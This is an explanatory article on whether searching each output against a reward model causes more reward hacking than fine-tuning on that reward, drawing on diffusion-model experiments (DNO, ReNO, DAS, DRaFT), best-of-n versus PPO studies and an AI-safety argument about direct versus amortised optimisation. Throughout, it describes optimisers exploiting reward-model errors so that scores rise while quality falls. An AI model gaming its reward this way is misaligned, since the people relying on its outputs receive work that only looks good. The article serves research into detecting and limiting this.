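# Is optimising each output at test time more prone to reward hacking than fine-tuning on the reward?

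## Two ways to use a reward model, and how reward hacking is measured

A generative model produces new text, images or other data that resemble its training examples. Its developers usually also want helpful answers or pictures that people like, but nobody can write a formula for these qualities. So developers usually use a reward model, or proxy reward, which is a second neural network that takes an output and returns a number that estimates how much people would like it.

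A developer can use a reward model's score in two ways. One is to search for a high-scoring output for each user request, without changing the generator. The other is to train the generator once, so that its ordinary outputs score higher. Both methods optimise a score that is wrong for some outputs, so both may produce outputs that score well but look or read badly. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation, when the proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Deciding which method is more prone to it takes both mathematics and experiments, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a fair test.

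### Reward models and their errors

Some tasks come with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems or programs with tests. Most do not, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, and there developers have to build the reward out of human data. The data are usually comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to give either one a mark. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring output x₁ to output x₂ is

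σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and training adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. A reward gap of 1 then corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only gaps matter. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so the numbers have no natural zero, and a score from one reward model means nothing on the scale of another.

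Reward models make many mistakes even on ordinary outputs. In the accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues collected for image scorers, HPSv2 picks the image that people preferred 83.3% of the time on its own dataset and 65.7% of the time on a rival one, where chance would be 50%. Optimisation adds to these errors because it changes which outputs the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, compares this to covariate shift, in which a predictor meets inputs from a different distribution than its training data. The optimiser produces outputs unlike those that people compared, so the reward model has little or no human data to guide its scores there. In the textbook's example, if longer answers tend to win the comparisons, the reward model may learn to use length as a cue. This does little harm until optimisation starts to favour answers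 because they are long.

### Searching each time, or training once

Much of the evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in stages until only noise is left, and teach a network to reverse the stages. To make a new image, the network starts from pure random noise and removes a little at a time over dozens of steps, guided by the user's prompt. Many sampling methods add no more randomness along the way, so the starting noise determines the image for a given prompt, and people can search over images by trying different starting noises. Developers can also distil the model into a few-step generator, a second network trained to reach roughly the same result in one to four steps. Each trial in a search then takes far less computation.

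Per-sample test-time optimisation keeps the model's weights frozen and searches for a high-reward output separately each time the model generates one. Suppose a user asks for a red bicycle against a blue wall, and the reward is an aesthetic score. The program makes an image, scores it, alters the starting noise, and repeats until the score is high enough. It returns that image and carries nothing over from the search to the next request. The simplest case in text is best-of-n, where the program writes, say, sixteen answers to a question and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

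Reward fine-tuning changes the weights once, so that ordinary samples score higher. For the image model, developers run many prompts, score the results and adjust the network. Two methods that recur below, DRaFT and AlignProp, pass the reward's gradient (the direction of change that raises the score fastest) back through the denoising steps to the weights. A third, DDPO, treats each denoising step as an action and uses reinforcement learning, which needs the score but not its gradient. For language models, developers commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights in many small steps. After fine-tuning, the user gets a single ordinary sample.

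*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as amortising the search, because the developer does the search during training and later requests take little compute. Searching separately for each request takes more compute per request but can use a new reward without retraining. A developer can also combine the two by running a search on top of a fine-tuned model.

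Reward hacking can occur even when the model's weights are frozen. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes it at inference as well as in training. In one set-up, a language model repeatedly revises its output using scores from an evaluating model, and the scores can keep rising while the text gets worse.

### The objective that both ways share

If a developer simply maximised r, the ideal result would be the single highest-scoring output, and for a flawed r that output is quite likely an error. The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model, the generator as it was before any reward came in. One looks for the distribution of outputs p that maximises

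E[r(x)] − α·KL(p‖p_base).

The first term is the average reward of outputs from p. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/p_base(x)) over outputs from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, grows as p moves away, and has the nat as its unit. The number α sets the price per nat. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution,

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/α)/Z,

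where Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The target keeps the base model's outputs and reweights them, exponentially, by their reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) organise their tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* around this target, and treat the various test-time methods as approximations to it. Dai and Du show that fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same one, through the identity

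E[r(x)] − α·KL(p‖p_base) = α·log Z − α·KL(p‖p*).

Since Z does not depend on p, raising the left side is the same thing as bringing p closer to p*.

These formulas are the same whether the computation happens in training or at test time. If a search and a fine-tuned model both matched the target distribution exactly, with the same r and α, their outputs would have the same distribution and hack the reward to the same degree. Any difference has to come from the penalty, which is often absent, or from how each method deviates from the target.

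The weight of the penalty, α, can make a large difference. Suppose the base model produces a visual flaw once in 10,000 images, and the reward model scores images with that flaw one unit higher than all others. With α = 0.5, the flaw appears in about seven of every 10,000 images from the tilted distribution. With α = 0.1 it appears in 69% of them, and with α = 0.05 in practically all of them. Dai and Du make the more general point that α limits how far anyone can exploit an inaccurate scorer.

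Some methods try to sample from the tilted distribution p*, while others only push the reward up. DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), a test-time method of the first kind, works with a population of candidate images. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) restates the guarantee that DAS's weighted samples converge to p* as the population grows. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also targets p*, though a network of limited capacity may concentrate on a few regions of it. Best-of-n is closely related. Dai and Du show that, when the reward is continuous, best-of-n samples exactly from a tilted distribution with α = 1/(n − 1), where the logarithm of the output's quantile among base samples replaces the reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, best-of-n also comes close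 to the KL-constrained optimum for the original reward.

Plain gradient ascent on the noise and the basic forms of DRaFT, AlignProp and DDPO have no such target. They raise the reward until somebody stops the optimisation or adds a restraint.

### How hard the test-time methods search

Best-of-n draws samples from the base model without guidance from the reward model, so it can return only outputs the base model could already produce. It needs about 1/q draws to find an output that has probability q under the base model. A best-of-100 search finds the flaw above in 1% of requests, and a best-of-10,000 search finds it in 63%.

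Particle resampling uses the same amount of computation more effectively. It denoises many candidates in parallel. At intermediate steps, it estimates the clean image each candidate will become, scores that estimate, copies the promising candidates and drops the others. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) compares three such methods. FK-Steering takes each new step from the unmodified base model and relies on resampling alone. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler and DAS also nudge the candidates along the reward's gradient. DAS introduces the reward gradually because estimates of the final image are poor when the noise is heavy.

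Gradient ascent is potentially the strongest of these methods. Each draw in best-of-n yields one number, while a gradient gives a direction for changing every coordinate of the noise at once. A few dozen steps may therefore reach an image that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. Gradient ascent requires a differentiable reward, and it has this potential advantage only when the ascent is repeated. Methods that adjust the sample only once at each denoising step often leave the reward under-optimised, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*.

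The computation required has limited gradient-based optimisation at test time, because each gradient has to travel back through the whole generator, but this limit is easing. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) stops the gradient at an attention layer inside the network. In the paper's tests on two recent image models, this method gave the highest target reward in every setting and took 30–65% less time than the gradient-based and candidate-based alternatives.

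### The scorers, and what they have in common

Six automatic scorers recur in the image experiments. Most are built on CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, or on BLIP, a later, broadly similar network.

| Scorer | What the score reflects | Backbone and human data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Match between image and prompt | CLIP; no preference data |
| Aesthetic | Visual appeal, whatever the prompt | CLIP features; human ratings of images |
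| PickScore | Overall preference, given the prompt | CLIP; about 585,000 choices by users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | Overall preference, given the prompt | CLIP; about 798,000 choices from 57 paid annotators |
| ImageReward | Preference, with more weight on the prompt | BLIP; about 137,000 expert comparisons |
| GenEval | Compositional correctness: 1 if the image passes every check, otherwise 0 | Object detector; no preference data |

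The standard check for hacking is a held-out reward, a quality measure that nobody optimised. If a search raises Aesthetic while ImageReward falls, that suggests hacking. The check is only as good as the independence of the two scorers, and the scorers in the table are not very independent. Four of the six share a backbone, and HPSv2 and ImageReward both drew prompts from DiffusionDB. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-following, adds that PickScore in practice tracks aesthetic appeal far more than detailed fidelity to the prompt, so a rise in PickScore after optimising Aesthetic is weak evidence that the images have improved.

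Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured one weakness that scorers share in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They compared 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with a visible structural fault such as a malformed object, and counted how often each scorer rated the clean image higher. ImageReward did so for 68% of pairs, HPS for 53%, which is close to chance, and Aesthetic for 42%, which means it rated the faulty image higher more often than not. A method that filled its images with such faults could therefore pass a held-out check that used HPS or Aesthetic.

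Language models have the same problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined several reward models in the hope that their errors would cancel. This reduced hacking, but some remained because all the models made similar errors. They also found that optimising one reward model may bring no gain on another trained on the same data, so even a very similar model can reveal some hacking. A falling held-out reward is therefore good evidence of hacking, but a rising one is much weaker evidence against it. A high score from the reward model that the method optimised is the weakest evidence, because the test is circular, a problem Liu and colleagues call "evaluation hacking".

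### Other signs of hacking

Often the easiest sign of reward hacking to see is that images stop following the prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions images that leave out the harder parts of an instruction, and others with huge lettering that satisfies a text-rendering reward but ruins the scene. The Aesthetic scorer is especially vulnerable because it doesn't take the prompt as input, so a lovely landscape can score higher than the bicycle the prompt asked for. GenEval and the CLIP score are the usual checks for prompt adherence.

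Lost diversity shows up only across many outputs, because a single image can look fine even if the method gives everybody nearly the same one. Researchers therefore generate a batch and check whether the average perceptual distance between images shrinks.

The decisive evidence of reward hacking is that people judge the output to be worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores going up while people find the images worse. Plotting a careful curve requires many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. This design gives exact measurements, but it assumes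 that the relation between a gold model and its proxies resembles the relation between people and the reward models trained on their judgements.

Distance from the base distribution, in KL or some other measure, indicates a risk of reward hacking more than it shows that hacking has occurred. A model has to move away from the base distribution to improve, so the distance alone is not enough to determine whether the change was good.

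These signs can also rest on different meanings of "worse": that the proxy has risen faster than true quality, that quality has dropped below its best point, or that it has dropped below the base model's. The answers differed when Hong and colleagues trained an image model on the HPS reward. Its pictures became over-saturated and full of malformed objects, and measures of compositional correctness fell, so it had plainly hacked its reward. Yet on a separate benchmark, WISE, an HPS-trained model still scored higher than the untrained one on realism, 0.45 to 0.36.

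### What a fair comparison holds equal

Reward hacking increases with optimisation pressure under any method, so a comparison between search and fine-tuning has to match that pressure. There are several ways to match it, and the choice can determine which method appears more prone to hacking.

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO in language models and concluded that KL should not be used to compare different optimisers. At equal KL, best-of-n both improved and over-optimised faster, which would suggest that the test-time method is more prone to reward hacking. At equal proxy reward, most of the difference disappeared. Reinforcement learning began with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but reached a higher peak gold score. They argued that KL is a poor basis for comparison because a model can drift far in directions unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed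 change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Others have raised practical objections to using KL. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large differences in response length that the estimated KL does not reflect. KL for best-of-n is usually calculated from a formula that depends only on n, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be far lower. Gradient search on images has a more basic problem, because it returns an image without a probability.

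Comparing methods at the same proxy reward is easier and probably better, but it can still mislead. Lee and colleagues optimised Stable Diffusion v1.5 for the Aesthetic score with several methods, two of which reached the same average, 7.22, from a base of 5.40. With DAS, the test-time sampler, the held-out ImageReward was 1.07, slightly above the base model's 0.90, and diversity was unchanged. With DRaFT, the fine-tuning method, ImageReward fell to 0.19 and diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. DAS did better here, but it aims at the tilted distribution while basic DRaFT only maximises the reward, so the difference may come from the penalty as much as from the timing. The DRaFT figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64, and it came from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation, which is a matter of judgement. Comparing the methods at 7.22 also doesn't show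 what happens at higher scores, which an extensive search may reach and a conservative fine-tuning run may not.

Compute is the remaining candidate for comparing the two methods. It works well enough within one family of methods. For example, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) compares test-time samplers under equal inference budgets. But there is no obvious way to match compute between search and fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning uses as much compute as 100,000 generations, after which each image takes one generation, while search takes 50 generations per image. The totals are equal after about 2,000 images. After a million, search has used about 45 times as much compute, although it still tried only 50 candidates for each image.

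## Why a separate search for each output could exploit more errors

A search for one image only has to raise the score of that image. Fine-tuning has to find a single set of weights that raises the average score over all the training prompts, and a change that helps on one prompt may do nothing on another. This is the main theoretical reason to expect more reward hacking from per-sample search. The argument is more convincing about the highest score each method could reach than about what real optimisers do.

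### The inequality

Let c be a prompt, x an output and r(x,c) the proxy reward. For each prompt, a fine-tuned model with weights θ produces outputs from some distribution π_θ, which is its policy. Suppose that search and fine-tuning can both reach exactly the same outputs. Then

E_c[max_x r(x,c)] ≥ max_θ E_c E_{x∼π_θ}[r(x,c)].

The left side is the average score if a search finds the best output for every prompt. The right side is the best average score that any one setting of the weights can achieve. The right side cannot exceed the left because, on any prompt, the average score of a policy's outputs is at most the score of the best output. This remains true after averaging over prompts, and it holds for every θ, including the best one. The two sides are equal only if some policy always produces a top-scoring output for every prompt.

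A policy can fall short because its weights compromise between prompts, but also simply because its samples are random, and some of them score below the best. A KL penalty separates the two effects, since the target is then itself a random distribution, the reward-tilted distribution p*. By the identity that Dai and Du use, perfect optimisation on prompt c achieves α·log Z(c) on the penalised objective, and a shared policy falls short of this, on average, by

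α·E_c[KL(π_θ‖p*)].

This shortfall is zero if one network can match p* on every prompt, so it comes only from the limits of the network or its training.

Neither formula includes true quality. If r = q + e, where q is the quality people would see and e is the reward model's error, then the extra proxy reward from search is some mixture of extra q and extra e. With a perfect reward model, search would just give better images. The argument therefore also assumes that much of the gain still available at high scores comes from e. That is plausible, because reward models are trained on few such high-scoring outputs, but only experiments can establish it.

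### The amortisation gap

Researchers had already measured a shortfall of this kind in variational autoencoders. These are generative models with two parts: a decoder that turns a short code into an image, and an encoder that takes an image and infers which codes could have produced it. One could instead do the inference by a separate optimisation for each image, so the encoder is an amortised version of that optimisation. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, define the amortisation gap as

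L[q*] − L[q],

where L is the objective, q is the encoder's answer for an image, and q* is the best answer of the same mathematical form. To find q*, they set the encoder aside and optimised the answer for each image separately until L stopped improving.

The amortisation gap was 1.34 nats on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). On a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs it was 37.47, or 72% of the total inference error. The gap also depended on the size of the encoder. On Fashion-MNIST it fell to 3.09 when each hidden layer had 500 units instead of 200. In a separate test on MNIST, an encoder with no hidden layers had a gap of 43.22. So amortisation adds much more error when the network is small for the variety of inputs it has to handle.

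Modern image generators are large and take the prompt as an input, which suggests that a fine-tuned generator falls only modestly short of the best score for each prompt. But developers often fine-tune only a small set of added weights, and users write prompts that were not in the training set. Cremer and colleagues found that encoders overfit, and that a larger encoder lost much of its benefit on new images. A fine-tuned generator may likewise fall further short of the best score on new prompts, while a search optimises for each new prompt directly.

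The gap is a defect in an autoencoder because L is the right objective, but some gap may be helpful when the reward is flawed. Even for autoencoders, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that restricting the encoder's capacity can keep the whole model from overfitting its training data. A policy with limited capacity might similarly fail to learn to exploit the reward model's more intricate errors, though it might also miss equally intricate improvements.

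### An analogy from adversarial examples

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers are a closer analogy, because the attacker also optimises an input to exploit a network's errors. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that makes a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for each image, which resembles per-sample search, or compute one universal perturbation and add it to every image, which resembles a policy that uses the same trick on every prompt.

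Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that a universal attack is a more constrained version of a per-image attack, so it usually needs a larger change. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, universal patterns typically change pixel values by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, while per-image changes of 2 are often enough.

A classifier that withstands all per-image perturbations of a given size therefore also withstands universal ones of that size, but the reverse need not hold. Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier against universal patterns of size 10. It was 42.0% accurate under such an attack, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary classifier. At the time, no ImageNet classifier could resist per-image attacks that large. Similarly, if a thorough search of some set of outputs finds no errors to exploit in a reward model,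 then no policy that stays within that set can exploit any. But a developer who fixes every error that fine-tuned models have exploited may still leave many that a search could exploit.

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) compared a single pattern shared across images with perturbations that a network produced for each image. Both were meant to make the classifier Inception-v3 give a chosen label, with changes of at most 10. Averaged over ten randomly chosen labels, the shared pattern succeeded on 52.0% of images and the per-image perturbations succeeded on 89.1%.

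This is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because the 89.1% also came from an amortised method. The researchers trained that network once, and it then needed only 0.28 milliseconds per image and no search. Most of the benefit of image-specific perturbations was therefore available without optimising separately for each image, and a search could have added at most another 10.9 percentage points. The universal pattern did badly because it could not depend on the image. A fine-tuned generator sees the prompt, so it is more like the network than the universal pattern.

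The advantage of image-specific perturbations also shrinks when the attacker can make larger changes. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. With changes of up to 5, the shared pattern achieved 79.5% of the labelling they wanted, and image-specific perturbations achieved 87.0%. With changes of up to 20, the shared pattern achieved 97.2% and image-specific perturbations 98.2%.

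The shared pattern even did better in one test, where the aim was to make the classifier VGG16 change its label to any other. It worked on 83.7% of images, while the image-specific network worked on 80.8%. The network could in principle have produced the shared pattern for every image, so its lower score was a failure of training. The inequality compares the best possible results, which optimisers often don't find.

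### A toy example

Suppose a reward model has eleven loopholes that raise an image's score without improving the image, and each image can use only one. One loophole, perhaps a slightly over-saturated look, adds 1 to the score on every prompt. Each of the other ten adds 3, but only on a different tenth of the prompts. For example, a fur texture might raise the score only when the prompt asks for an animal.

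An unlimited search finds the right pattern for every prompt and gains 3 each time. A policy that ignores the prompt does best by using the shared loophole, which gains 1, because any one of the other patterns would gain only 0.3 on average. A policy that has learned the right pattern for k of the ten kinds of prompt, and uses the shared loophole on the rest, gains 1 + 0.2k on average, which reaches 3 when it has learned all ten.

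Real searches are limited. Suppose the base model produces the shared loophole in one image in 100 and the right pattern for the prompt in one in 1,000. Best-of-n then gains 3 − 2(0.999)ⁿ − (0.989)ⁿ on average.

| Optimiser | Average gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 0.52 |
| Policy blind to the prompt | 1.00 |
| Policy that has learned five of the ten kinds of prompt | 2.00 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 2.26 |
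| Policy that has learned all ten kinds | 3.00 |
| Unlimited search | 3.00 |

Best-of-n needs about 130 draws to match even the blind policy. A short search can therefore exploit fewer errors than fine-tuning, but an unlimited search would exploit at least as many.

Training also has the advantage of building on earlier successes, whereas a search starts from nothing on each request. In 100,000 training samples, the base model would produce the shared loophole about 1,000 times and each of the other patterns about ten times on prompts where that pattern works. Each success can make the same pattern more likely in later samples for similar prompts. But if the policy soon uses the shared loophole in nearly every image, it will rarely produce the patterns worth 3 and may stay near a gain of 1.

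The size of the rare errors also matters. If each prompt-specific pattern added 15 instead of 3, even a blind policy would choose one of them, since 15 on a tenth of the prompts averages 1.5. It would ruin all its images to get a huge score on a few. Shafahi and colleagues had a similar problem when they optimised universal patterns. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so a single badly misclassified image can dominate the average. They capped the loss on each image to get a pattern that worked widely.

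### Where the argument fails

The inequality assumes that both methods can reach the same outputs. Fine-tuning changes the generator, so it may produce images that the frozen model cannot produce from any starting noise. If one of those images used a loophole worth 5, a fine-tuned model could score higher in the toy example than even an unlimited search. For text, the limit is usually the number of draws. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, but best-of-n would need about ten trillion draws to find a text with probability e⁻³⁰.

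The strength of the search also matters. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider gradient ascent on the noise more prone to reward hacking than best-of-n, because it can find rarer high-scoring images. A result for best-of-16 is therefore weak evidence about gradient search, even though both run at test time on a frozen model.

The argument is also much weaker if the same errors recur on many prompts, because a shared policy could then exploit almost as many of them as a separate search for each output. Classifiers have errors like that. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one pattern for each of six classifiers from 10,000 training images, then added it to 50,000 other images. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10, yet altered the label on between 78% and 94% of the new images. For one classifier, a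 pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, altered the label on more than 30% of the new images. If reward models have similar errors, training on a modest set of prompts could teach a generator tricks that work on most others.

Such errors may also be harder to detect. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the classifier VGG-19 also changed the labels that each of the other five networks gave to more than half of the images. Similarly, a fine-tuned generator that learns to exploit a recurring flaw in one reward model might also get higher scores from held-out reward models, and those scores would then understate the hacking. This is speculative, since classifiers are not reward models and per-image perturbations can transfer between networks too.

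### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a more general case that the two approaches carry different risks. A direct optimiser works out its response when a situation arises. A typical example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program explores possible sequences of moves before each turn. An amortised optimiser instead learns from a dataset of problems and solutions, and then goes straight from a new problem to an answer. In the notation used here, a direct optimiser returns

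x*(c) = argmax_x r(x,c),

while an amortised one returns f_φ(c), the output of a network with weights

φ = argmin_φ E_{(c,x*)∼D}[L(x*, f_φ(c))].

D is the dataset of solved cases and L measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded solution.

The reward appears only in the first formula, and the safety claims follow from that. With unlimited compute, a direct optimiser finds the highest-scoring output, so its behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser with unlimited compute only becomes a better model of the solutions in its data. Millidge concludes that if the data make unsafe behaviour improbable, more compute should make an amortised optimiser safer, and the main remaining danger is that the network generalises wrongly. On this view, amortised systems should stay close to their past behaviour and are probably much safer overall.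 For reward models, this suggests that per-sample search is the more dangerous option, and becomes more so as compute gets cheaper.

Reward fine-tuning fits the second formula poorly. Millidge counts policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family to which PPO and DDPO belong, as amortised, because the finished network repeats behaviour that earned reward and does not optimise the reward afresh. That describes the finished network fairly, but training has no fixed dataset of good solutions. The model generates its own outputs, and the reward model's scores determine which become more probable. One reply to the post suggests that collecting outputs by best-of-n and then fine-tuning on them by ordinary supervised learning would match the definition more closely. A single round of that exposes the model only to the loopholes that best-of-n found. PPO can keep finding new ones, since each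 round of samples comes from a model that has already moved towards high scores.

A related objection is that a developer with unlimited compute would use it to generate unlimited experience, and if that experience included unwanted solutions, the amortised agent would learn to produce them. Somebody would have to remove them from the data, which might be as hard as keeping a direct search away from them. This objection seems right for reward fine-tuning, because the reward model cannot filter out its own errors and gives high scores to the outputs that exploit them.

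Other commenters doubted that amortised systems are as predictable as Millidge suggests. The post relies on scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance changes predictably with its size or training data. One commenter asked why regularities measured on familiar inputs should predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar ones, when nobody can list all the unfamiliar inputs it might receive.

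Millidge accepts that a trained network might itself contain a search, but thinks a single pass through current networks leaves little room for one. Several people who replied were less confident, and pointed out that a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes, and that people can build a search around any model. The distinction between optimising each output and fine-tuning is therefore less clear for language models that reason at length before they answer. A fine-tuned model that drafts and compares several answers does some optimisation for each request, guided by whatever it learned about the reward in training.

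### Predictions that experiments can check

Suppose one copy of a base model is fine-tuned on a proxy reward until the reward stops rising, while another is left unchanged and its outputs are optimised for the same reward by a search with more and more steps. If both methods can reach the same outputs and the search is strong enough, its proxy reward should eventually match or exceed the fine-tuned model's. If most of the extra reward comes from errors in the proxy, held-out rewards and human ratings should get worse as the search's proxy reward rises. With a short search, the fine-tuned model should often hack the reward more.

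The argument is much less predictive when both methods reach the same proxy reward. In the toy example, best-of-130 and the blind policy both gain about 1 on average. All of the policy's images contain a flaw, compared with about 76% of the search's, but 12% of the search's images contain one of the patterns worth 3. Which set is worse depends on how much each flaw spoils an image, which the inequality does not account for.

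Researchers can test the amortisation gap more directly by varying the number of training prompts. If fine-tuning on a single prompt removes the need for compromise, its remaining shortfall should come only from sampling noise and imperfect training. The gap should then widen as the prompts become more varied, shrink as developers train more of the weights, and be larger on prompts outside the training set. If it stays small throughout, compromise between prompts does little to restrain reward hacking.

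Finally, the flaws from a strong search should vary more from one prompt to the next than those from fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model should tend to repeat a few flaws across many prompts, such as the same colours or the same glossy texture, because those are the easiest for shared weights to learn. To check this, researchers could have people label the flaws in both sets of images, without knowing which method made them, and count how often each flaw recurs.

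## How gradient search over the noise exploits an image reward

Gradient ascent on a frozen diffusion model's noise is potentially the strongest way to optimise each output separately. If such searches exploit more of a reward model's errors than fine-tuning does, the effect should be easiest to see here. Experiments do show reward hacking, some of it severe, but the damage depends heavily on how the search is allowed to change the noise and less on how far the reward rises.

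### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, studied the plainest form of this search, which they call DNO and later presented at the ICML 2025 conference. If z is the noise and M(z) is the image that the frozen model makes from it, DNO looks for the z that maximises r(M(z)). For each image, the program does the following:

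1. It draws z from a standard Gaussian distribution, as it would for any image.
2. It runs the whole sampler, which takes 50 denoising steps in most of their experiments.
3. It scores the finished image.
4. It sends the gradient of the score back through the reward model and all the denoising steps to z.
5. It moves z a little in the direction that raises the score, and goes back to step 2.

With a deterministic sampler, z is only the starting noise. Tang and colleagues instead use a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and they optimise this noise along with the starting noise. This gives the search about 50 times as many numbers to adjust. The highest reachable reward cannot be lower than with the deterministic sampler, because some choice of the added noise reproduces that sampler exactly. In their tests the reward also rose faster. The finer control presumably also gives the search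 more ways to exploit errors in the reward.

DNO takes much longer than ordinary sampling. Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated an image in 2 seconds on one A800 GPU, with an average Aesthetic score of 5.37. DNO reached 5.75 after one minute, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five, while best-of-n reached only 6.53 in ten minutes. Using 20 denoising steps instead of 50 made the search faster, and DNO then reached 6.77 in one minute.

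Tang and colleagues also prove that the updates work, in the sense that

E[r(M(z_{t+1}))] ≥ E[r(M(z_t))] + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2)·E‖g_t‖².

Here g_t is the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise after t updates, ℓ is the step size, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the noise changes. If ℓ is below 2/L, the average reward cannot fall, and it keeps rising until the gradient is zero for practically every starting noise. But r is the proxy reward, so the theorem would hold equally well for a reward model that gave higher scores to ruined images, and it doesn't guarantee that the ascent stops while the images are still good.

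### ReNO and one-step generators

ReNO, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar loop to distilled generators that need only one step. The search adjusts only the starting noise, and each gradient passes through the generator once instead of 50 times. ReNO also penalises noise of an unusual length. It maximises

r(M(z)) − λ·L_norm(z), where L_norm(z) = −log p(‖z‖)

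and p is the probability density of the length of a Gaussian vector with N coordinates. The penalty is smallest when ‖z‖² = N − 1. For the one-step model SDXL-Turbo, N is 16,384, so the penalty pulls the length towards 128.

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, reran ReNO alongside their own method. They allowed 50 iterations on SDXL-Turbo, which took about 20 seconds per image, and 200 on the larger FLUX-schnell, which took nearly four minutes. One-step generators make each update need much less compute, but a user can still over-optimise by running more updates.

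Some of ReNO's reward gains come from real improvements in the images. In Hwang and Sung's tests, unoptimised images from another one-step model, SD-Turbo, were poor, with an average ImageReward of −2.28. Optimising Aesthetic with ReNO raised the Aesthetic score from 4.19 to 7.56 and also raised ImageReward to 0.17. With SANA-Sprint, whose images were good to begin with, ReNO raised Aesthetic from 6.79 to 7.61 and left ImageReward almost unchanged. A search has more room to make real improvements when the base model's typical image is bad.

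### How the noise stops looking like noise

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, optimisation exploits a shortcut in the reward, but the images still resemble the model's ordinary output. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution hacking, the pretrained model would almost never produce the optimised image. They consider the second kind common in DNO and trace it to the noise.

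A diffusion model learns from Gaussian noise. When a noise vector has thousands of coordinates, its length is almost always close to √N, where N is the number of coordinates, and the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, yet practically no random draw lands near it. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion an all-zero vector, the image contained nothing recognisable. A vector of normal length that repeated the same quarter four times also gave a poor image. A penalty on length alone, like ReNO's, would miss that repetition.

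Gradient ascent can move the noise z into regions unlike the noise the generator was trained on, because the reward doesn't depend on whether z looks like a random draw. The generator then makes large errors and produces a strange image, which the reward model scores highly, so the hacking involves both networks.

In a toy example, Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring, then optimised the noise for a reward that was highest at a point outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. They then asked Stable Diffusion for a "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the average value of all pixels. By about 20 steps, the duck looked blue and their measure of how typical the noise was had fallen almost to zero. By 50 steps, the duck was white.

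### DNO with and without a restraint

To test the explanation, Tang and colleagues ran DNO with and without a regulariser that penalises statistically unusual noise, using 1,000 random seeds for each experiment. In one set of runs, the prompts asked for black animals and the reward was brightness; in another, they asked for white animals and the reward was darkness. With the regulariser, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout, according to the CLIP score and a second image–text matching score. In example pairs with almost the same reward, the animals generated without the regulariser were more likely to be the wrong colour.

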